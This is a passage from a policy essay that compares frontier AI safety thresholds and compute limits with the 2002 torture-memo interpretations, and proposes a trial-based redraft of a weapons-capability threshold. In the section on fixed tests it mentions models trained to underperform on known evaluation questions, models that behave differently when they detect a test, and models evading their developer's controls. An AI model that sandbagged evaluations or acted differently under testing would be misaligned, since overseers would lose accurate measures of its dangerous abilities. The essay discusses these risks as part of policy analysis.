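On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Whether California's law covers them depends on their total operations across the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company therefore can't get below the limit by leaving out reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training. Anthropic seems to have included it, since *backslashN's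 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on Twitter that the company's figure covers reinforcement learning.

The statute also counts the computation used to train earlier versions of a model. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then improves it twice, using 2 × 10^25 each time. No single stage exceeds the limit, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the last version is a frontier model. If Kaplan's figures cover only the new training for each release, some Claude models could still be over the limit.

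Even if those models are under the 10^26 threshold, the law almost certainly still covers Anthropic, because one large model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote "most", which implies that some models used more. The forum user Vladimir_Nesov guesses that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 and that Mythos and Fable may have been above it. The table applies the definitions to four imaginary companies.

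| Company | Has it released a frontier model? | Is it a frontier developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and another with 5 × 10^25 | Yes, but only the larger one | Yes |
| Improves its own model in stages until the total is 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes, the final version | Yes |
| Never uses more than 9 × 10^25 on any model | No | No |
| Spends 10^24 adapting another company's model, which took 3 × 10^26 | Arguably | No, because it did not use that much computing power itself |

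Anthropic resembles the company in the top row. It has to publish a safety framework, but some duties apply only to particular models. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, according to the National Law Review. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.8, California did not require a report for that model. Anthropic nevertheless considered the model capable enough to need safeguards against helping people make weapons, and published a system card of more than 240 pages.

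The statute doesn't cover the company in the third row, whatever its model can do. This gap in coverage is likely to grow because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and thinks the methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a newcomer could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations. If efficiency then improved 2.8-fold a year, which was Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to early 2024, the newcomer would need less than 4 × 10^25 a year later, and its model would fall outside the statute even if the statute were read correctly.

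A developer may also be able to shift some of the computing to another model through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output and gains some of its abilities at low cost. California's definition covers the computing used to train the small model and any earlier model that the developer modified, but it does not mention the computing used to train the large "teacher" model. New York's legislature had already addressed distillation in the bill it passed in June 2025. Under that bill, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of computing.

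Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations because of what it can do. The Commission has to use judgment in such cases, so developers have less certainty, but a dangerous model isn't automatically exempt because its training was efficient.

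### Whether outsiders can check the number

California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it told the Department of Technology to review them every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are, and whether people outside the company can verify the result. These are close to the qualities of an operational criterion. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to enact any new figure.

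Computing power does well on the first two points, because a company plans its large training runs in advance and counting operations is much simpler than deciding whether a model can replace a specialist. But outsiders have trouble verifying it. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the estimate after Anthropic's statement. Two auditors with the training records would probably agree on the total, but the public does not have those records and has to trust the company.

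The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If lawmakers copied that phrase, a company could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve one step of an otherwise automatic process.

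Limits can also be based on a model's performance instead of the resources used to train it. Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Better training methods would not weaken such a limit as they weaken California's computing-power threshold, because a more efficient model has a lower loss even if it used no more computing power.

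But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which California's count includes. A company could stop just short of the limit on loss and then make the model much more capable with reinforcement learning. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

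## What the cases share, where they differ, and what would resist narrowing

A computing-power limit and the word "severe" are very different ways to set a threshold, but someone has to apply each one, and that person may prefer one answer. The table compares who applied the threshold in each case and what constrained them.

| | Torture statute, 2002–2005 | "Hostilities", 2011–2026 | Army Field Manual | Anthropic's thresholds | OpenAI's cyber thresholds |
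| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who interprets the text | OLC | The President, on his lawyers' advice | Each agency and its lawyers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee |
| Who gains from a narrow reading | The CIA and the White House | The President | Prisoners, because the list grants permission | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Was the reasoning public? | No, until leaks and later releases | Yes for Libya, no for the boat strikes | The list is public | Largely, with redactions | Largely |
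| Legal protection | Strong, through good-faith reliance | Little needed, since courts stayed out | Strong for listed methods | Almost none | Some, if California accepts OpenAI's reading |
| Could the interpreter amend the text? | No | No | The Defense Secretary can, within limits | Yes, with the board's approval | Yes |
| Who got the benefit of the doubt? | The interrogator | The President | The prisoner | The public in 2025; less clear since February 2026 | The public on hacking ability, OpenAI on autonomy |

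In every column but one, the interpreter or the interpreter's client gained from a narrow reading. The exception is the Army Field Manual, which is a closed list of permitted methods, so a narrow reading permits fewer of them.

A company's reading of its own policy protects it much less than an OLC opinion protected the CIA. That reading can still help under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If OpenAI's framework did not call for misalignment safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI did not break that law by leaving them out. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so Anthropic has less to gain from such a reading.

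### Interested interpreters and moving definitions

Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. OLC's lawyers had a stronger incentive of the same kind in 2004, when a finding of torture would have implied that CIA officers had committed serious crimes.

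The companies' decisions mostly fit this account. They were cautious about Opus 4, Astra and Anthropic's accelerating research, where crossing a threshold called for safeguards they could largely provide. OpenAI made the clearest narrow reading in February, and it concerned safeguards the company did not yet have.

Definitions also changed as models came close to meeting them. Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher test in the same month that it struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 met it, and it rewrote its definition of CB-2 weeks before it assessed Mythos 5. Yoo's drafts of the 2002 opinion also changed while the CIA waited for an answer.

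Timing alone is weak evidence, because people tend to notice flaws in a definition when they apply it to a real case. The direction of the changes is more informative, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds for AI research in 2024, for help to state weapons programs in 2025 and for sabotage in 2026. But in February 2026 it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why. GovAI guesses that Anthropic no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe.

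Some texts also offered a way around the definition. The 2002 lawyers argued that necessity could excuse torture. From October 2024 until the rewrite, a footnote in Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI points out that using this clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Anthropic published the clause in advance, but many readers still thought its promise to pause was firm.

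### What separates a safety framework from the interrogation opinions

Government lawyers and AI developers may use similar drafting techniques, but their moral responsibility is quite different. The classified 2002 opinion allowed the CIA to waterboard a particular man in its custody. A company that wrongly places a model below a threshold makes it more likely that someone will commit a terrible crime with it, but perhaps nobody ever will. The company is also not excusing an act that a criminal statute forbids.

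The questions also differ in how much anyone could know. In 2002 a lawyer could have learned a good deal about waterboarding from the trials in Yokohama and Manila, or by undergoing it, as Levin later did. There is no comparable record of a well-funded group using Mythos 5 to design a novel weapon, so even a completely disinterested scientist would find CB-2 hard to apply.

The companies have also been much more open. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the CB-2 revision, and OpenAI disclosed most of the facts that count against its reading of the disputed clause. Anthropic also lets employees report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates its board on the reports every quarter. Philbin, by contrast, said the vice president's counsel threatened to block his promotion after he objected to some of OLC's advice.

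A developer may also keep safeguards on a model that it finds to be below a threshold. Anthropic put strong biology protections on the public version of Mythos 5 after placing the model below CB-2. By contrast, OLC's finding that waterboarding was not torture removed the main legal barrier to using it.

The AI thresholds are worse in one respect, though, because nobody outside the companies chose how much help with a weapon is too much. Congress had at least chosen "severe" as the limit before OLC misread it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to this arrangement in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, citing Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year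 per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. An AI developer measures the risk, chooses the acceptable level and decides whether its own product exceeds it.

The comparison with the government lawyers is strongest on incentives and technique. OpenAI's February decision is the closest match, because the company left the text unchanged, chose the reading that suited a finished product and treated a lack of evidence as a reason to proceed. The CB-2 revision is a weaker match, because Anthropic changed the text publicly and had a respectable scientific argument for the new version.

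### "All lawful uses"

It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparison of the 2002 opinions with AI capability thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West make a related charge of "safety revisionism". They argue that AI developers have replaced established safety terms with ill-defined ones, but they judge developers by the standards of nuclear and defense engineering.

A contract dispute in early 2026 was closer to the issue, because it concerned who decides what the law allows. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude models available for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

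Within hours OpenAI took the contract and agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It listed red lines of its own against domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. The Decoder reported that the phrase "leaves plenty of wiggle room". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, interpreted OpenAI's statements to mean that it thought anything that crossed its red lines was already illegal.

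If he is right, OpenAI's limits are only as strong as the government's reading of the law, and OLC's reading is usually final within the executive branch. In August 2002 OLC considered waterboarding lawful, so a supplier whose contract permitted every lawful use would have had little ground to object to helping with it unless it disputed OLC's opinion.

Anthropic's approach is safer because it names the forbidden uses, so a new legal opinion cannot permit them. But those uses also need definitions. A Lawfare commentary supported Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain label but included the advice to the company that "your red lines need some refinement". Lawyers could argue at length about how many Americans the government must watch before surveillance counts as "mass".

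### Rules, standards and biased judges

In a 1992 article, Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, compared the work that rules and standards require. A rule takes more work to write, because someone must work out the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to predict what it requires and judges have to decide each case. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar conduct, such as driving, and standards suit rare or varied events.

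AI thresholds fall between these. A dozen developers have safety frameworks, and the largest assess several models a year. Arguing over "significantly" each time would be wasteful, so it makes sense to settle the meaning once. But models change so quickly that this meaning may soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organization Fathom and favors a market of independent verifiers, objected in a press release carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

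Kaplow was mainly concerned with the cost of making good decisions, while the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave more attention to who makes them. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer described a rule as a generalization that will be wrong in some cases. A restaurant that bans dogs to protect its diners from noise will turn away a silent guide dog. People may still sensibly prefer the rule if they don't trust the person at the door to judge each dog.

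An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 models need assessment and 20 are really dangerous.

| Method | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral expert | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed test | 3 | 8 |
| Developer's own expert, who settles close calls in its favor | 6 | 1 |

The neutral expert does better than the test in both columns. But if the only available expert works for the developer, the test catches three more dangerous models than that expert and wrongly restricts seven more harmless ones. The test is then the better choice if missing a dangerous model is more than about 2.3 times (7 ÷ 3) as bad as restricting a harmless one. Missing one is surely that much worse when the threshold concerns weapons that could kill millions of people, but it might not be when the threshold concerns help with minor fraud.

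Fixed tests have other weaknesses that the table leaves out. Testers may write a test for one route to a weapon and miss a model that helps with another. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them without removing the underlying ability. This could happen by accident if engineers keep adjusting a model until its score looks safe. The model might also behave differently when it detects a test, which is why Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to understand how evaluations can mislead.

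A numerical threshold can also protect a company instead of the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

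These figures closely resemble the ones in California's SB 53, but there they identify risks that a developer has to address in its framework, while in the draft they limit what the government can stop. "Imminent" would be easy to narrow, since a model that could help a group build a weapon over two years might not pose an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

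### CB-2 as a trial

CB-2 depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a leading specialist. A trial could replace much of that judgment by counting how many teams finish a project that normally requires such a specialist. Nobody should run such a trial with a real weapon, so the teams would work on a harmless project that requires the same scarce expertise. The numbers in this redraft are illustrative.

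*A model crosses CB-2 unless a valid trial shows otherwise. The rules for the trial are:*

1. Before the model finishes training, the developer registers the trial with an outside biosecurity organization. The registration states how much time and computing each team will get. The organization chooses the project, writes a checklist for completing it and keeps both secret until the trial begins.
2. Forty-five teams of three scientists work on the project for eight weeks. Twenty teams of recent PhDs use the new model with its safeguards off. Another twenty use only the best models of 2023. The last five also use 2023 models, but each includes a leading specialist.
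3. Three graders with no financial ties to the developer apply the checklist without knowing which tools a team used. The majority decides.
4. The trial is valid only if at most one of the twenty teams without the new model or a specialist succeeds, and at least three of the five specialist teams do.
5. The model crosses CB-2 if at least three of the twenty teams using it succeed.
6. If the developer does not complete a valid trial, the model counts as having crossed.

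The validity rule prevents cheating in the choice of project. A project that was too easy would measure only ordinary competence. Every model would fail an impossible one and be judged safe, so a few specialists have to show that the project can be done.

With only twenty teams, chance still affects the result. The table shows how often a valid trial would put a model over the threshold, depending on the share of such teams that would succeed in the long run.

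| Teams that would succeed with the model | Chance of at least three successes in 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 30% | 96% |

The trial works well for a model that would help 30 percent of teams succeed, but it would usually miss one that helped only 10 percent. That gap is serious because ten independent groups, each with a 10 percent chance, would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Lowering the trigger to a single team would catch 88 percent of models at the 10 percent level, but also a third of the models in the top row, which hardly help anyone. Running the trial with more teams would reduce both errors, but it would cost more.

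The redraft settles some arguments that the current wording leaves open. If a model gives excellent advice but can't detect its own errors, assessors count how many teams finished instead of debating whether the model replaces a specialist. Anthropic would also have had to run the trial for Mythos 5 or treat the model as having crossed CB-2, rather than making what it called a much less clear judgment.

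The redraft would still miss help to a government program that already employs specialists. To cover that, the test could add specialist teams who use the new model, with a second trigger if they finish in half the usual time. An eight-week project also can't show whether a model helps with problems that take two years. And a harmless project can't show how many people a weapon would kill, so the redraft would count some models that could help only with weapons less deadly than COVID-19.

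The trial would take 1,080 person-weeks. At 40 hours a week and the $150 to $250 an hour that reviewers of Mythos 5.1 assumed for a comparable scientist, pay alone would cost $6.5 million to $10.8 million. A leading developer could afford that, but eight weeks is a long time between models. A developer in a hurry could skip the trial and apply the CB-2 safeguards. Anthropic already uses similar protections on its public models, so this default would not necessarily delay a release.

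A company could find ways around this version too. It might run private pilots and register only the kind of trial its model was likely to fail, so the registration should cover pilots. It might recruit scientists who don't care whether they succeed. A large bonus for finishing would discourage this. Or it could register a tiny computing budget, like the $50 that reviewers criticized in the testing of Mythos 5.1. The outside organization would need the power to reject the plan.

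### Who should interpret a threshold

A trial leaves less to interpret, but someone still has to decide whether the harmless project was a fair substitute for a weapon. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, quotes her as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

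*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a release |
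| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to stop a company from narrowing its own thresholds, because the government would write the standards and test the models against them. But most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take 18 months to start. Anthropic revised its policy five times in the first seven months of 2026, so its thresholds could change considerably by then. OpenAI has endorsed the idea of mandatory outside review under the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

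The federal arrangement for audits is voluntary for now. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since promised to hire external auditors by December 31, a deadline they could meet by signing a contract. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

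California has gone somewhat further. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to verify what they claim. Verification could expose selective use of facts. It would do less about a vague threshold, because a verifier can confirm every test score and still have no basis for saying how much help is "significant".

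An auditor paid by the company has a reason to keep it happy. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favorable finding, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract could still feel pressure. Anthropic recognizes this in its own policy, which states that outside reviewers should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

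Government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict of interest but might have a political one. OLC was a government office, and it gave other parts of the government the answer they wanted. A defense department eager to use a model may not want another agency to find it too dangerous. The evaluators would need secure jobs, permission to publish and some independence from the agencies that buy AI.

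They would also need enough staff. In comments on one proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a government check on new models would be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, allows. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

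Whoever interprets a threshold should publish the interpretation before seeing the test results. OLC also gave its advice in advance, but in secret and to the agency that wanted permission. If an outside body had ruled in early 2026 that "significantly help" in CB-2 included saving an expert team six months, Anthropic could have disputed the ruling or changed the policy, but it could not have left readers to guess how it would apply the words to Mythos 5.

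### Changing a threshold while a model is near it

An outside interpreter is of little use if the company can rewrite the text the next day. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", so it does not have to give advance notice. The Defense Department, by contrast, has to publish changes to the Army Field Manual 30 days in advance. A similar period would give outside scientists time to point out which models a new definition would exclude. Changes that only tighten a threshold could take effect immediately.

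A company required to give notice could still plan a revision around a release. A stricter rule would forbid amendments while a model is being tested, but a large developer is nearly always testing something. Judging each model by the text in force when its training began would be more workable. Under that rule, the May revision of CB-2 could have applied only to models that Anthropic started training after May 26. But a company would sometimes have to apply a definition it knew was wrong, perhaps for a year.

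The least disruptive remedy is to judge each model under both the old and the new text for a fixed period, such as a year, and publish both results. If they differed, the stricter result would determine the safeguards until an outside reviewer agreed that the new definition was better. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have corrected CB-2 in May, and readers would have learned whether Mythos 5 crossed the April version. The company could adopt the rule now without new legislation, and doing so would add only a few pages to a system card. But publishing both results would give outsiders little help if the old threshold was too vague for anyone to check the answer.
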